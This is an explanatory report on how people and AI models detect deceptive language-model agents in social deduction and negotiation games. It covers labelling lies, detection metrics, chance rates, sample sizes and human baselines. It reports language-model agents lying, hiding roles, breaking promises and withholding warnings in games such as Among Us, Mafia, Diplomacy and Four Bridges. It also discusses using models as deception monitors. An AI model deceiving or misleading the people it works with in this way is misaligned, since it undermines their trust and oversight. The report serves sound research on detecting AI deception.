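# How well people and AI models detect deceptive language-model agents in live social deduction and negotiation games

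## The games, the players and what there is to detect

In social deduction and negotiation games, players talk to one another, and some gain by misleading the others. In a social deduction game such as Werewolf, also called a hidden-role game, a secret minority works against the majority while pretending to belong to it. In a negotiation game such as Diplomacy, everyone's side is public, but players hide what they plan to do next. Researchers now have large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) play these games, sometimes with people and sometimes only with other models, and count how often the other players catch a player who is misleading them.

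Games suit research on detecting deception because the truth can be checked afterwards. After a game of Werewolf, the cards show who the werewolves were, and after a turn of Diplomacy, everyone can read the orders. Outside a game, it is often impossible to establish whether a negotiator meant a promise. Here, the deceiver is the player, human or language model, who gains by giving others a false belief. The detector is the person or model that tries to tell who is deceiving or which message is a lie.

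### The rules

In Diplomacy, seven players each run one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War and fight over 34 supply centres, the provinces that let a country keep armies and fleets. Whoever controls 18 wins. All units have the same strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a defender, and a player soon needs a neighbour's help. Each turn opens with 15 minutes of talk (30 before the first turn), much of it in private groups of two or three. Under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything and no agreement binds them. Everyone then writes orders in secret and reveals them together. The rulebook gives an example of a lie. Russia has an army in Prussia and tells Germany that it will leave. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. Russia orders its army to stay, so all three units remain where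 they are.

Werewolf and Mafia are the same game with different themes. Dimitry Davidoff invented it in Moscow in 1986, and Andrew Plotkin later added the werewolves. Plotkin's rules page, *Werewolf*, describes a game for seven or more people, including a moderator. At night everyone closes their eyes. The two werewolves then open theirs, recognise each other and silently choose a victim. Next, one villager, the seer, points at a player and learns from the moderator whether that player is a werewolf. During the day the survivors talk and kill one player by majority vote. Dead players reveal their cards and may not speak again. The villagers win by killing both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the surviving villagers in number. *Time to Talk* (Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky, 2025) moved the game into a text chat for 7 to 12 players, exactly one of them a language model. Games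 of up to ten players had two mafia members, and larger games had three.

Avalon replaces the killing with sabotage. Five to ten players go on quests, and a bit over a third of them are secretly evil. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes openly on it, and each member of an accepted team hands in a card face down. Good players must hand in a success, while evil players may hand in a fail, and one fail is usually enough to make the quest fail. When a team of three fails, the result shows that at least one of the three is evil, but not which. Evil wins after three failed quests. After three successful quests, good can still lose. Dized's *Ending the game and assassinating Merlin* explains that an evil player, the Assassin, then names one good player, and evil wins if that player is Merlin. Merlin is a good player who knows from the start who some or all of the evil players are, and he has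 to use that knowledge without revealing who he is.

Secret Hitler has a similar shape. A liberal majority faces a few fascists, one of whom is Hitler, and each round the table elects a president and a chancellor. The president secretly draws three policy tiles, discards one and passes on two; the chancellor discards another and enacts the last. Liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. Fascists win by enacting six of their own, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three are in place. Under *The Rules of Secret Hitler*, the president and chancellor may both lie about the tiles they saw, and the deck gives them an alibi. It normally starts with 11 fascist tiles and 6 liberal ones. An honest pair enacts a fascist policy only when all three tiles are fascist, which on the first draw has probability

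$$\frac{11}{17}\cdot\frac{10}{16}\cdot\frac{9}{15}\approx 0.24.$$

The president's claim "I had no choice" is true about one time in four, but a president who discarded a liberal tile will say the same thing.

*Among Us* is a video game for 4 to 15 players, according to its Epic Games store description. Crewmates do small tasks around a spaceship while one or more impostors fake tasks and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. Finding a body or pressing an emergency button starts a meeting, which is the only time players can communicate, according to GameWith's *Among Us* guide. A meeting ends with a vote that may eject someone. The crew wins by finishing the tasks or ejecting every impostor. Many research versions replace the screen with text, as *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does, and they differ in what players can see and how much they can say.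 The map in *AMONGAGENTS* (2024) has 14 rooms and a security room with cameras. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one turn of speech lasts at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves little room for elaborate lies or careful questions about them. *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses eight players, two of them impostors, and allows each living player up to three turns of chat before the vote.

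Bargaining under private information needs hardly any rules. One side knows something that matters to both, such as the condition of a used car or the size of a sum to divide. Suppose two players must split some money that only one of them has seen. The informed player sees $100, claims that it is $40 and offers $20, half of the claimed sum. The other player can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Such games have no secret teams and may involve no conversation beyond the claim and the offer, so players show suspicion by refusing or making a tougher counter-offer. Credulity is how far a player's beliefs or offers follow an unverified claim by a party with a reason to mislead.

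Detection rates mean different things in Werewolf and Among Us because the players have different evidence. An ordinary villager in Werewolf has almost nothing to go on except what people say, how they vote and who dies, whereas a crewmate in Among Us may witness a killing. If someone saw the impostor kill, a correct vote is poor evidence that players can recognise a lie.

### A lie, a hostile role or a machine

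"Catching the deceiver" can mean identifying a false message, a player with a hidden hostile role, or the AI player. Reports often mix these up, and a player can be good at one and very bad at another.

Players lie in Diplomacy, but they have no hidden roles. Everyone knows which country each player controls and that each wants to win, so the task is to judge whether a particular message is honest. In hidden-role games, the task is usually to judge a player's role, and lying is an imperfect guide to that. Good players may have excellent reasons to mislead. Merlin does so throughout a game of Avalon, and the seer in Werewolf tries to steer suspicion towards a known werewolf while passing for an ordinary villager. Hitler is the most dangerous player in Secret Hitler, but the strategy advice in *The Rules of Secret Hitler* is that Hitler should play as a liberal and generally avoid lying. A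 Hitler who follows this advice falsely claims to be a liberal but may say nothing else untrue, so checking that player's messages one at a time would find very little.

Even in Diplomacy, it is not always clear which messages count as false. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, point out that some top players deliberately deceive without saying anything outright untrue. The game's designer, Calhamer (1975), in *Introduction to Diplomacy*, describes players who agree with everyone before the first move, even when the agreements conflict, and decide which ones to keep only while writing their orders. Such a promise isn't sincere, but the player hasn't yet decided to break it, so whether a detector is right to call it a lie depends on what the player later chooses.

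Bot identification, or telling which player is a machine, is a separate task from detecting deception, since people and machines can both lie or be honest. In games with Cicero, a Diplomacy-playing AI, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked players separately whether a message was a lie and whether another player was an AI. In the Mafia games that Eckhaus and colleagues ran, players knew that one of them was an AI but not which one. They voted out suspected mafia during play and named the suspected AI afterwards. The AI was sometimes mafia and sometimes a bystander, so recognising it was not by itself evidence of which side it was on.

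Players may not separate the question of whether someone is an AI from the question of whether they are lying. A player who identifies the AI might distrust it for that reason alone, or vote it out because removing the AI seems to be the point of the exercise. If the AI happens to be mafia in that game, the vote counts as a successful detection, and a tester who only counts votes can't tell whether the player detected any deception. Testers can partly check for this by measuring how often the same players vote out the AI when it is innocent.

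### Who judges whom

Detector and deceiver can each be a person or a model, which gives four pairings.

| | The deceiver is a person | The deceiver is a model |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector is a person** | People judging people | People judging models |
| **The detector is a model** | Models judging people | Models judging models |

To test whether models are harder to catch than human deceivers, researchers have to change the deceiver while keeping the detectors, the game and the rules the same. For human detectors, this means comparing people judging models with people judging people (the human baseline). For machine detectors, it means comparing models judging models with models judging people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people vote out a model werewolf in 40 games out of 100. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model is harder to catch than a person. It is harder to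 catch if the same detectors vote out human werewolves in 60 games out of 100 under the same rules, but easier if they do so in only 25.

Each column of the table compares how well people and models detect one kind of deceiver. This comparison is useful to anyone who wants to use a model as a monitor, but it can't establish how well machines deceive. Games played entirely by models are the easiest to run in bulk but the hardest to interpret here. When model villagers fail to find a model werewolf, the werewolf may be a skilled deceiver or the villagers may be poor detectors, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

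A game that mixes people and models can sometimes show how well the same players detect human and machine deceivers. In the Mafia chat of Eckhaus and colleagues, there are always at least two mafia members and only one model. Whenever the model is mafia, it therefore has a human partner, and the same bystanders face both deceivers in the same conversation. This controls for the detectors' skill, though imperfectly, because partners can defend or sacrifice each other, so what happens to one depends on what the other does.

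### Judging during play and judging from a transcript

In live detection, a participant judges during play whether other players are being deceptive, and can speak, ask questions and act on a suspicion. Transcript detection is a different task, even when the words are identical, because the reader judges from a written record and takes no part in the game.

A live detector has something to lose, and loses it through too much suspicion as well as too little. Germany wastes a turn by believing Russia about Prussia. Yet a Germany that believes nobody has no allies, and Calhamer warns that players who make no alliances can attract suspicion and a pre-emptive attack. A reader can mark every message as a lie and suffer nothing worse than a bad score. (For a model at the table, "stake" has to mean the goal in its instructions or the reward in its training, which may or may not produce the caution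 that a person shows.)

A live detector can also question the players. *The Rules of Secret Hitler* recommends making players explain their actions and asking a presidential candidate in advance whom they would investigate. The answers provide evidence that would not otherwise exist, and later actions can contradict them. Someone reading the transcript has only the answers to questions that others asked.

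But questioning a player reveals the suspicion. In *Werewolf*, players look suspicious whether or not they accuse someone. The werewolves also choose whom to kill each night, so a villager who openly accuses the right player may not live to cast the next vote. The seer, who may know for certain that a player is a werewolf, has the strongest reason to keep quiet. What players say, and perhaps how they vote, can therefore understate what they have worked out. The nightly killings also let the werewolves influence who is left to detect them late in the game.

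Players in a spoken game can't go back and check what was said. Plotkin recalls a werewolf who recited the history of the game and swapped two of the names, presenting a night-time murder victim as someone the village had voted to kill. The dead player knew better but had to stay silent. With a transcript, the other players could have checked. Text games blur the difference between playing live and reading a transcript, especially for models. The agent that Eckhaus and colleagues built receives the message history, with timings, each time it decides whether to speak. A model detector of this kind has the advantage of a transcript during live play, which people around a table do not.

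Finally, a detector in a live game must act before the truth is known. Players vote before roles are revealed, and in Diplomacy each player commits to orders without seeing anyone else's. The truth comes out sooner in some games than in others. In Plotkin's version of Werewolf, the villagers learn immediately whether they have killed an innocent player, and can review who argued for the killing. In Secret Hitler, an executed player's side stays secret unless that player was Hitler, so the group can go several rounds without discovering a mistake.

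A reader, by contrast, can take as long as they like and may have more to read than any player did. A full record of a Diplomacy game contains what Russia told Germany and what it told Austria without Germany's knowledge. It may also contain the outcome, unless the experimenter cuts the record off before then. But a reader can't ask the players anything. It isn't obvious whether the reader's task is easier or harder overall than the player's, so a detection rate from transcripts can't stand in for one from live play.

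Some measurements fall in between. A player who names a suspect after the game took part in the conversation but no longer risks anything by answering. In other cases, players mark messages as lies during the game, in a form that only the researchers see. These players judge under the pressure of play, but their marks, unlike a public accusation, don't reveal their suspicion to the deceiver.

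## Labelling deception and computing a detection rate

Researchers compute a detection rate by comparing a detector's judgements with a truth label, a record of which messages or players were deceptive. They get this label in at least five ways, and the choice can greatly change the result.

### Where the truth label comes from

The most direct way to label deception is to ask the sender. In some Diplomacy studies, players mark each message they send as a lie or the truth. This can catch the many lies that leave no trace in the orders. In *Should I Trust You?* (2025), Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues sorted the lies in twelve games between people that Peskov and colleagues had collected in 2020. The senders had marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, but only 286 of those were deceptive proposals or promises about moves. The rest included false excuses, feigned loyalty and withheld information.

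Some messages in the same twelve games have no usable label from the sender, however, and *PU-Lie* (2025) treats those as a mixture of lies and truths instead of assuming that they are honest. People also disagree about which messages are lies. For the Cicero games, Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts relabel 1,611 messages that human players had sent. The senders had called 75 of them lies and the experts called 16 of them lies, with only three in common. The experts weren't necessarily right, since only the sender knows what he or she meant. A bigger problem for comparing human and machine deceivers is that Cicero did not label its own messages.

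In hidden-role games, researchers can instead use a role label, which classifies a player as deceptive by assigned role, whatever the player says. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) do this for Mafia in *Hidden in Plain Text*, writing of the mafia role that "we define its utterances as lies". This takes little effort, and nobody can dispute who held which role. The label works well for testing whether a detector can find the mafia, but poorly for testing whether it can find lies.

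The difference is easy to see in FIBS, a dataset that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, built from 163,016 transcripts. One part contains statements that language models made during meetings in Among Us, with separate labels for the speaker's role and for whether the statement contains a falsehood. A judge model assesses falsehood from what the player really knew. It does so in two passes, and the researchers keep a statement only if both verdicts agree. They chose equal numbers for the four combinations:

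| | The statement contains a falsehood | The statement contains no falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **The speaker is an impostor** | 1,616, all from ordinary play | 1,616, of which 313 are from ordinary play |
| **The speaker is a crewmate** | 1,616, none from ordinary play | 1,616, all from ordinary play |

In one example, an impostor who has just killed Red suggests that the group discuss which tasks are finished and who was where. The model's private reasoning describes this as a "concise and misleading statement", but the suggestion asserts nothing false. Hollinsworth and colleagues exclude statements that the judge calls misleading but not false, so the judge presumably saw this one as harmless. In another, a crewmate falsely claims to have seen Blue use a vent, which only impostors can do. Labelling statements by the speaker's role would count the impostor's suggestion as a lie and the crewmate's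 false claim as honest.

The table can't show how often this happens in ordinary play. Crewmates rarely lied, so the researchers replayed situations with an added instruction to assert a particular falsehood. They got most of the impostors' true statements similarly, by telling the model to state only truths or to confess. The Werewolf part of FIBS is better evidence that hostile players say true things unprompted. In ordinary play, werewolves and their allies made 1,673 statements in which the judge found no falsehood. Role labels are no use for the bargaining games in FIBS, where neither side has a deceptive role. Sellers and buyers still sent 3,477 messages that the judge marked as false, such as denials of known defects and claims about nonexistent competing buyers.

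In Diplomacy, researchers can also compare promises with orders. Suppose that player $i$ promises player $j$ a move $a$, and later submits the set of orders $A_i$. Wongkamjan and colleagues define a broken commitment as

$$BC(a,A_i)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a\notin A_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and treat agreeing to someone else's proposal as a promise too. This works for people and machines alike, and nobody has to confess. But it can't capture a false offer of alliance that names no move. It also counts honest changes of mind. In one game, England told Germany that it was holding London, marked the message as true, and then moved its London army to Edinburgh. England may have changed its mind after writing, or may have marked a lie as true, and the orders can't settle which. Wongkamjan and colleagues count such cases as deception regardless of intent, on the grounds that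 they alter the listener's beliefs and plans. That is a reasonable choice if the question is how often players can rely on a promise, but less so if it is how well they spot liars.

Software that extracts the promises also introduces errors. For example, when Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, Italy agreed to do so if an attack dislodged its unit. The software recorded this as a promise to move *to* Serbia and wrongly flagged Italy for breaking it.

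A language model can also label its own statements, but it may use a very loose standard. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), models playing Werewolf labelled 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive, including 107 of the 150 made by ordinary villagers.

The remaining option is a judge model, which reads the messages and applies a written definition. The definition has to separate lying from being wrong, because a villager who sincerely accuses an innocent player has said something false without lying. The labelling prompt in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) therefore limits the judge to the private information that the speaker had when speaking.

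The breadth of the definition matters even more. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four language-model agents in a game with four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and an agent that enters the fourth loses a point. One agent knows which room is bad. The researchers classified this agent's behaviour as deceptive in 73% of runs, but their definition includes staying silent while another agent plans to enter the bad room. Of the 392 runs in the main condition, only one fell into the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge. Each run gets a single category, so other runs may also contain false statements, but it would still be badly wrong to read the 73% as the share of games in which the agent lied.

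Casey and colleagues took more care over judging than is usual in this kind of work. Three judge models labelled each message without knowing the roles or the outcome, and fixed rules combined those labels with the facts of the game. The three resulting classifications were identical in 346 of the 392 runs. Three people who classified a sample of 24 runs agreed with the final category 85% of the time on average, which is encouraging, though the sample is small. In FIBS, the estimated share of wrong labels is 0.74% across the whole dataset, but a label counted as wrong when another language model disagreed with it, so the estimate would miss errors that the models share.

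Casey and colleagues also distinguish what an agent wrote from what the others received, since the game can cut off long messages. The two versions led to different classifications in 13 of the 392 runs. The received text is the right one for measuring detection, because the others can't detect a lie they didn't receive.

### From labels to scores

Once every message has a label, there are four possible outcomes. The detector can accuse a lie (a true positive, $TP$), accuse an honest message (a false positive, $FP$), pass over a lie (a false negative, $FN$) or pass over an honest message (a true negative, $TN$). The usual scores are

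$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},$$

$$F=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}.$$

Precision is the share of accusations that are correct, and recall is the share of lies that the detector detects. The F-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either is low.

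Suppose that players send 1,000 messages and 50 are lies, a base rate of 5%. That is close to the rate in the twelve human Diplomacy games. Here is how four invented detectors would score:

| Detector | Lies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accuses | 0 | 0 | 95% | undefined | 0% | 0 |
| Accuses 100 messages, 30 of them lies | 30 | 70 | 91% | 30% | 60% | 0.40 |
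| Accuses half the messages at random | 25 | 475 | 50% | 5% | 50% | 0.09 |
| Accuses every message | 50 | 950 | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0.10 |

The detector that never labels anything a lie has the highest accuracy, although it catches no lies. The only detector with any skill has the second-highest accuracy because its 70 false alarms outnumber the 30 lies it catches.

This happens with real data too. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested their software for finding broken commitments against expert labels on 4,792 messages, 28 of which the experts considered lies. The software flagged 39 messages, 20 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. Its accuracy works out to 99.4%, but a program that never flagged anything would also score 99.4%, with 28 errors instead of 27.

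Precision also depends heavily on the base rate of lies. The skilled detector in the table catches 60% of lies and wrongly accuses about 7% of honest messages. If it kept those two rates on a test set of 500 lies and 500 honest messages, its precision would rise from 30% to 89%, even though the detector had not improved. Researchers often balance a dataset, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, and there are good reasons to do that when training a detector. But precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to what share of accusations would be correct in an ordinary game.

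Whether to prefer precision or recall depends on what happens after an accusation. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to prompt a human player to take a second look at suspicious proposals, so they aimed for recall rather than the best F-score. But when they asked a language model directly whether messages were deceptive, it flagged nearly half of them. Their test set had 80 lies in 1,000 messages, so flagging 500 messages gives a precision of at most 16%, even if every lie is caught. In Diplomacy, where players need allies, that many warnings might well do more harm than good.

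Some detectors give a probability instead of a yes or no. Such a detector is well calibrated if, among the messages to which it gives a 60% chance of being lies, about 60% are lies. A common score for probabilities is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of messages, $p_i$ is the probability that the detector gives to message $i$ being a lie, and $y_i$ is 1 if it is a lie and 0 if not. Lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. But the base rate causes trouble here as well. With 50 lies in 1,000 messages, a detector that answers 5% every time scores 0.0475, which looks superb, and it is perfectly calibrated. It also can't tell one message from another. A Brier score is therefore only informative next to the score for always answering with the base rate $b$, which is $b(1-b)$.

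### What guessing would score

The chance rate is the score that random guessing would reach under the same rules. Suppose that two of ten players are mafia and the detector has to name two suspects. There are

$$\binom{10}{2}=45$$

possible pairs, and only one contains both mafia members, so a guesser names both with probability $1/45$, or 2.2%. Of the 45 pairs, $\binom{8}{2}=28$ contain only innocent players. The other 17 contain at least one mafia member, so the chance of naming at least one is $17/45$, or 37.8%. Kao and colleagues got practically the same figures, 2.20% and 37.77%, by simulating a million random guesses.

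So a detector that "finds the mafia" in half of all games is far better than chance if it must name both members, but only 12 percentage points better if naming one is enough.

These figures apply to an outside reader. A villager in the game knows that he or she is innocent, which leaves nine suspects and 36 possible pairs. The chance rates rise to $1/36$ (2.8%) for identifying both and $15/36$ (41.7%) for identifying at least one.

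Chance rates also rise during the game. The mafia don't kill their own members, so anyone who knows the rules can cross off each night's victim. An outside reader who does this and then guesses at random will name at least one of the two mafia members 41.7% of the time after one night, 46.4% after two and 52.4% after three. A detector's score can therefore improve from day to day even if it gets no information from what players say. Kao and colleagues compare every day of play with a single chance rate, which is probably too low for the later days because it still counts eliminated players as possible suspects.

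### Why wins and votes are weak evidence

Werewolves may win most games because the rules favour them, so their win rate alone doesn't show how well the villagers detect them. The Mafia rules that Kao and colleagues use have ten players, two of them mafia, and a daytime vote before the first killing. If the group drew lots each day to decide whom to eliminate, nobody would be detecting anything or need to deceive. The bystanders would still win with probability $69/320$, or about 22%, and the mafia would win the other 78% of games. With one mafia member instead of two, the mafia would win only 49%. A mafia win rate of 70% would therefore be better for the bystanders than drawing lots in the two-mafia game, but much worse in the one-mafia game.

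Diplomacy has a similar problem. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other with different levels of communication. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres on average. The best form of communication added only 0.2 centres compared with sending random messages, and the uncertainty on that figure included zero. Because the country affected results so much more than communication did, we can infer very little from a win in these games about who fooled whom.

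Votes are closer to what we want to measure, but they mix detection with persuasion. If one villager works out who the werewolf is and convinces six others, one act of detection produces seven correct votes. The answer may also come from the seer, who learned it from the moderator. Conversely, a villager who has the right suspect but can't convince anyone may join the majority against someone else because a lone vote would achieve nothing, and that ballot counts as a failure to detect.

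Public votes make this worse because later voters can see earlier votes. If the first of seven villagers picks a werewolf 30% of the time and the other six always copy that vote, 30% of all votes will be correct over many games. Seven villagers voting independently with 30% accuracy each would produce the same average, so the average can't show whether the later voters made their own judgements.

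Night kills also distort the votes. If werewolves kill whoever suspects them most, late votes understate how well the original group could detect werewolves. But correct votes also become more likely by chance as players die. In a ten-player game with two werewolves, a villager who votes at random picks a werewolf 22% of the time at the start, and 40% of the time when six players remain, including both werewolves. These effects push the share of correct votes in opposite directions, and nobody can separate them using vote totals alone. Privately asking each player before each vote how likely every other player is to be a werewolf would avoid much of this problem, but it would slow the game down and perhaps make people more suspicious than usual.

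### How many games a test needs

Differences in detection rates are often smaller than a modest experiment can measure. Say that people catch human deceivers in 60% of games and model deceivers in 50%. For a standard test that finds a real difference of this size 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the number of games needed for each kind of deceiver is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384,$$

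where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. That makes nearly 770 games in total. With 35 games on one side and 28 on the other, the numbers that Kao and colleagues had, the 95% margin of error on a difference between rates of this size is about 25 percentage points either way.

Small samples can still reveal large differences between models. Casey and colleagues ran each model 49 times and found deception rates ranging from 6% for one model (95% interval 2% to 17%) to 100% for three others.

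The 384 refers to games, and treating every judgement as a separate observation inflates the count. Kao and colleagues had their detector judge the same games again after each day of play, which produced 111 judgements from 35 games between models and 87 from 28 games between people. If a mafia member reveals their role on the first day, every later judgement of that game is more likely to be correct. Judgements by seven villagers who hear the same clumsy lie are not independent either, nor are judgements of hundreds of messages between the same two Diplomacy players. The 17,289 messages in the human Diplomacy data come from only twelve games.

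If there are $m$ judgements per game and the correlation between two judgements from the same game is $\rho$, the number of independent judgements that would be equally informative is roughly

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{\text{total judgements}}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Fifty games with seven votes each give 350 votes. If votes in the same game have a correlation of 0.5, an invented but plausible figure for players who have just argued with each other, the 350 votes carry as much information as about 88 independent ones. If everyone copies the first voter, the correlation is 1 and they carry only as much as 50. The simplest safe method is to compute one score per game and treat games as the units. Alternatively, a tester can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole games, which keeps judgements from the same game together. If the same people play several games, the tester also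 has to account for the correlation between their results.

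## Setting the human baseline by measuring how well people catch people

Most research on how well people detect lies comes from psychology laboratories, where the usual result is about 54% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments show what raises or lowers detection rates, but testers shouldn't use the 54% figure as the human baseline for a game.

### Judging lies in the laboratory

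*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 published and unpublished documents in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 messages from 16 strangers, usually on video with sound. A typical message lasted 52 seconds. Across the 292 groups of judges who sorted messages into lies and truths, average accuracy was 53.98%. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, though much of that spread came from small samples.

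The judges were better at recognising truths (61.34% correct) than lies (47.55%), because they tended to believe what they heard. The groups also differed more in how suspicious they were than in how well they could tell a lie from a truth. This makes accuracy depend on how many of the messages are lies. If $h$ is the share of honest messages, $T$ the share of truths that judges recognise and $L$ the share of lies that they recognise, then

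$$\text{accuracy}=hT+(1-h)L.$$

Nearly all the experiments used equal numbers of lies and truths, and judges were 54% accurate on that mix. If 95% of the messages were honest, as in Diplomacy, judges who identified lies and truths at the same rates would be 61% accurate. But their precision, the share of messages they judged to be lies that were lies, would fall from 55% to 6%.

In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Serota, Park and colleagues (2014) ran three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants and found that accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, both for judges who took part in the conversation and for those who only watched. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data, also out of concern about the even split between lies and truths. It starts from truth-default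 theory, which holds that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious.

Games differ from these experiments in other ways too. Only about 12% of the groups Bond and DePaulo counted had any special incentive to catch lies, and the judge talked with the possible liar in fewer than one group in ten. A Werewolf player has an incentive to catch lies, talks with the suspects, and sees who votes for whom and who dies. The rules guarantee that someone is lying about their role, so players are probably more suspicious than people watching a stranger on video. The question is often different as well. Someone who has to pick two mafia members out of ten players would be right far less than 50% of the time by guessing.

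### Catching lies in Diplomacy

Peskov and colleagues collected twelve Diplomacy games between people for *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), the closest thing to the laboratory task in a real game. The sender of each message marked whether it was a lie, and the recipient marked whether it seemed to be one. The researchers told players that lying typically means saying something you know is false to deceive the listener. Wongkamjan and colleagues later collected similar marks in games with Cicero, where people also lied to one another.

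Senders marked 4.9% of the messages as lies, so the chance rate for the F-score is very low. A recipient who marked messages at random could expect at most about 0.09, by calling every message a lie. False proposals and promises about moves are rarer still. Wongkamjan and colleagues put them at under 1.7% of all messages, so calling every message deceptive would score about 0.03. A human score for lies in general is therefore the wrong baseline for a detector that looks only for false promises.

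Peskov and colleagues also trained a classifier that used the message, the earlier conversation, and the balance of power between the two players. It predicted lies nearly as well as the recipients did, but it worked from a transcript, while the recipients judged during play.

The recipients' marks are the better human baseline for a live test because they come from people with a stake in the outcome. They also distinguish believing a lie from distrusting an honest ally, two failures that a single score combines. A tester who uses these data should calculate precision and recall separately for the recipients, game by game.

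### Finding the hidden side in Mafia and Werewolf

The human evidence for hidden-role games comes from two very different groups: strangers whom researchers recruited online for one short game, and Werewolf players who have played at least a thousand games.

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, recruited 460 English speakers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They watched an instructional video, passed a quiz and played Mafia by text under false names. The final corpus has 44 games with 421 players, 87 of them mafia. Each night the mafia had one minute to choose a victim, and the group then had two and a half minutes to talk and vote. Everyone received $2.50 for taking part, plus pay for time spent waiting, so catching the mafia earned them nothing extra. Kao and colleagues later reused this corpus for their comparison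 with games between models.

The conversations were hurried, averaging only 49 messages per game. In one game, a player accused Mandy six seconds after the first greeting because "Mandy is an evil name". Mafia members sometimes said that it was too early to vote anyone out, or invented a motive for an innocent player.

The bystanders won roughly a third of the games, which is close to what they would win with no detection at all. In a ten-player game (the average was 9.6) with two mafia and a killing before the first vote, eliminating a player at random each day would give the bystanders a win about 30% of the time (94 in 315). This comparison slightly understates the bystanders' skill, because the mafia also vote and can always vote against innocent players, so bystanders have to detect something just to match random elimination. Still, people in these games don't look like a demanding baseline.

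A more direct measure would be how often bystanders voted for a mafia member. Ibraheem and colleagues recorded the votes but did not report this. On the first day, a bystander chooses among eight living players, two of them mafia, so a random vote would be right 25% of the time.

They did report how well their classifiers identified the mafia from the transcripts. They trained the classifiers on 39 games and tested them on the other five, in which 39 players spoke, ten of them mafia. The two best classifiers were 74% accurate, compared with 62% for random guessing and 74% for calling every player a bystander. The researchers acknowledge that calling everyone a bystander would be the best strategy if the aim were to classify players one at a time.

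The F-score of 0.50 for the mafia is more informative. Each classifier had to name ten suspects, so 0.50 means it named five of the ten mafia members and accused five bystanders. Picking ten of the 39 players at random would do at least that well about one time in 18. The classifiers also tended to rank mafia members as more suspicious than bystanders, so what players say probably contains some information about their roles, but five games are too few to tell how much.

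Silence was an even easier clue, and using it took no skill. Of the 72 players who never spoke, 69 were bystanders. Most of the silent players were probably the first victims, because each of the 44 games began with the killing of a bystander who had not yet had a chance to speak. The researchers left silent players out of the test. Including them would give the same detector a higher score.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues, 2020), makes the stronger claim that a classifier outperformed human players, separating mafia from bystanders with 70.3% accuracy. It also reports that the mafia talked more than bystanders, even though groups tended to vote out talkative players. The classifier result would be the most relevant of all, but it can't serve as a human baseline because the paper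 is a one-page abstract that gives no score for the human players, number of games or chance rate. In the 2022 corpus, calling everyone who spoke a bystander would be right 76% of the time, so the classifier's 70.3% is worse than that unless the 2020 test had a more even mix of roles. The classifier may have outperformed the human players only because they did badly.

Experienced players do much better, at least in a game that gives them more help. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent KTO*, had 17 experienced Werewolf players write down their reasoning and their guesses about everyone's role as they played. Each game had three werewolves and six players on the village side, including a seer, a witch who can rescue one victim and poison one player, and a guard who protects someone each night. In 51 games set aside for testing, the village side cast 484 votes, 76.7% of them for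 a werewolf.

The chance rate is high here because a third of the players are werewolves. After the first killing, a villager has seven living players to suspect, three of them werewolves, so a random vote is right 43% of the time. If the witch or guard saved the victim, there are eight to suspect and the rate is 37.5%. The 76.7% is well above both, but it includes votes by the seer, who may know from the night before that a player is a werewolf, and by villagers who believed the seer. It therefore measures how well an experienced village finds werewolves by every means the game provides, not just by working out who is lying from what they say.

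Ye and colleagues then had language models do the same voting task from the records. One was MaKTO, which the researchers had trained for Werewolf in two steps. It first learned to imitate the experts, using 331 other games, and then played against a range of models and was trained further on which of its individual moves were good or bad. "Imitation only" in the table is a model of the same size that had only the first step. "Sides judged correctly" is the share of players the detector placed on the right side, and the F-score measures how well it identified werewolves.

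| Detector | Votes for a werewolf | Sides judged correctly | F-score | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced people | 76.7% | 76.1% | 0.742 | 4.8% |
| MaKTO | 73.8% | 78.4% | 0.734 | 1.5% |
| Imitation only | 71.1% | 79.3% | 0.734 | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 69.4% | 68.0% | 0.587 | 2.3% |
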